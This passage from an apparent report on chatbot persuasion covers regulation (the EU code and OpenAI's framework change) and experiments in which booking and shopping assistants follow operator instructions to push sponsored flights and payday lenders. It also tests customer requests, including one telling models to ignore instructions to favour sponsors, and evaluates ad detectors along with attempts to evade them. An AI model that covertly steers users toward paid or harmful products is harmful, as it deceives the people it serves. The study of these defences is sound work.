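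Companies that sign the chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that standard and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) accordingly includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, and argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour.

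OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safeguards. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, which now covers only severe risks whose harm would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The framework therefore no longer requires OpenAI to delay a model because of its score on a persuasion test, although the EU code still requires the company to assess the risk.

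OpenAI's decision is easier to defend than it may seem. Opinions that AI has changed tend to drift back, and nobody has shown that persuasion by AI has caused a catastrophe, so persuasion fits badly among risks such as biological weapons. But a threshold has the advantage of committing a company before it knows which model it will want to sell. A policy on political campaigning also doesn't protect users from chatbots that sell them products such as sleeping pills.

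Google DeepMind's threshold wouldn't help her either, because a model could recommend flights at twice the necessary price to every customer without causing harm on a severe scale. Everyday training matters more to such customers, and it can work. Wu and colleagues found that one model, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never promoted payday lenders. Instructions can also help. When researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But an operator that finds one model too restrictive can choose another, including one it can download and retrain.

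### Asking for a comparison table

Users can give instructions too. In May 2026, Maier and colleagues reported a repeat of the flight experiment, in which a booking assistant's instructions favour certain airlines. This time, the customer added a short request. They tested four requests on ten freely downloadable models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials for each combination of model and request. The table gives the share of trials in which the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

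| Customer's request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

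The customer's request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. Only IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro still made them in more than 1% of trials (8%). The request also worked better than the company's instructions. Telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while asking for a table lowered it to zero.

The table probably explains only part of the result. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much as the other one. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. A customer who cares about something other than price would need a different request, and nobody has tested one for products that are hard to compare, such as novels or sleeping pills. The researchers also gave the models both flights, so the table could include every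 option. A shopping assistant that searches for products itself could leave out the best one.

Maier and colleagues argue that harmful products are an exception. All twelve models usually promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble, and someone who needs money today cannot shop around. In their view, only safety training can protect them. This is plausible, but they tested the table only on flights. A table showing each loan's total cost might help some borrowers, though it would be of little use if every lender listed charged ruinous interest.

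They also recommend teaching the request in schools, since a short lesson costs far less than retraining every chatbot. The saving depends on how many people use what they learn. If 5% of customers always asked for a table, the average rate for the ten downloadable models would fall only from 46.9% to

0.95 × 46.9% + 0.05 × 1.0% = 44.6%

Price-comparison websites could reach more people, as they did when airfares became confusing. But those websites often earn commission themselves.

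### Software that detects advertisements

Software could also look for advertisements in chatbot answers, as ad blockers do on web pages. Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on about 33,000 chatbot answers, nearly a third of which contained advertisements inserted by language models. They then tried to evade the detectors, as an advertiser might, by using newer models and subtler styles of advertising.

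The best detector, which labels individual words, still found about 99% of the advertisements. Software on a phone or laptop may have to use a lighter detector, and the lighter ones did much worse. One, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, found 91% of the kind of advertisements it had trained on but only 43% of the covert ones that newer models had written.

The published figures imply that the random forest also flagged about 5% of answers that contained no advertisement. If 100 out of 10,000 answers contained a covert advertisement, the random forest would flag 43 of them and about 530 answers without one, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. The best detector would flag 99 of the 100 and roughly 20 answers without an advertisement.

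Even that detector detects only promotional wording, not whether anyone paid for it. A paid recommendation of a pill can use exactly the same words as an honest one. If a sponsor pays a chatbot's operator to leave out a rival product, the answer contains no advertisement for the detector to find.

### Teaching people to recognize tactics

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that inoculation could build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease. To inoculate people, a teacher warns them that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weak example of the argument or tactic and explains what is wrong with it. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled earlier experiments and found that inoculation increased resistance to later persuasion by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on average.

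The effect is smaller outside the laboratory. In a study published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulative tactics as advertisements on YouTube. When tested within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better at identifying the tactics than people who had not seen the videos. The gain was modest, but each view cost only about five cents.

The benefit also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied a game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by producing it themselves. In experiments published in 2021, the effect lasted three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but largely disappeared within two months when they didn't. The tests seem to have worked as reminders, so a single lesson at school would probably not protect an adult for long. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several studies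 of such games and concluded that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including true news.

Most of this research concerns posts and articles, which don't change in response to what the reader says. The lessons may also cover the wrong tactics, since chatbots seem to change opinions more by supplying many facts than by using fear or guilt. If a chatbot lists ten true findings in favour of a pill, someone who has learned to spot scaremongering will find nothing wrong with them, and would do better to ask what the chatbot has left out.

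### Who carries the burden

| Remedy | Who has to provide it | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI or "Sponsored" label | The operator | Notice it and discount the advice by the right amount |
| Warnings about tactics | Someone who can see the chatbot's plans or instructions | Read them and keep them in mind |
| Testing and training | The developer | Nothing |
| Request for a table | Nobody | Know what to ask for and ask every time |
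| Advertisement detector | A software company | Install it and put up with false alarms |
| Inoculation | Schools, platforms or governments | Remember the lesson months later |

The main objection to leaving defence to users is that they can't guard against an influence they don't notice. The experiments largely support this objection, since few of the people whom Salvi's and Sabour's chatbots secretly steered seem to have noticed. So users who ask for a comparison only when a chatbot seems suspicious will rarely ask for one.

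The objection is weaker against habits, because someone who always asks for a table before buying doesn't need to notice any manipulation. But people who form such habits are probably careful already, and those who depend most on a chatbot are unlikely to start checking its advice.

A company could protect users automatically, without any effort on their part. For example, a shopping assistant could begin every recommendation with a table of prices and commissions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* proposes that when a user objects or asks for the other side, the model should drop its hidden aim or hand the conversation to a model without one. The technology for the table already exists, but an operator that earns its money from commissions has little reason to provide it unless the law or its model's developer requires it.
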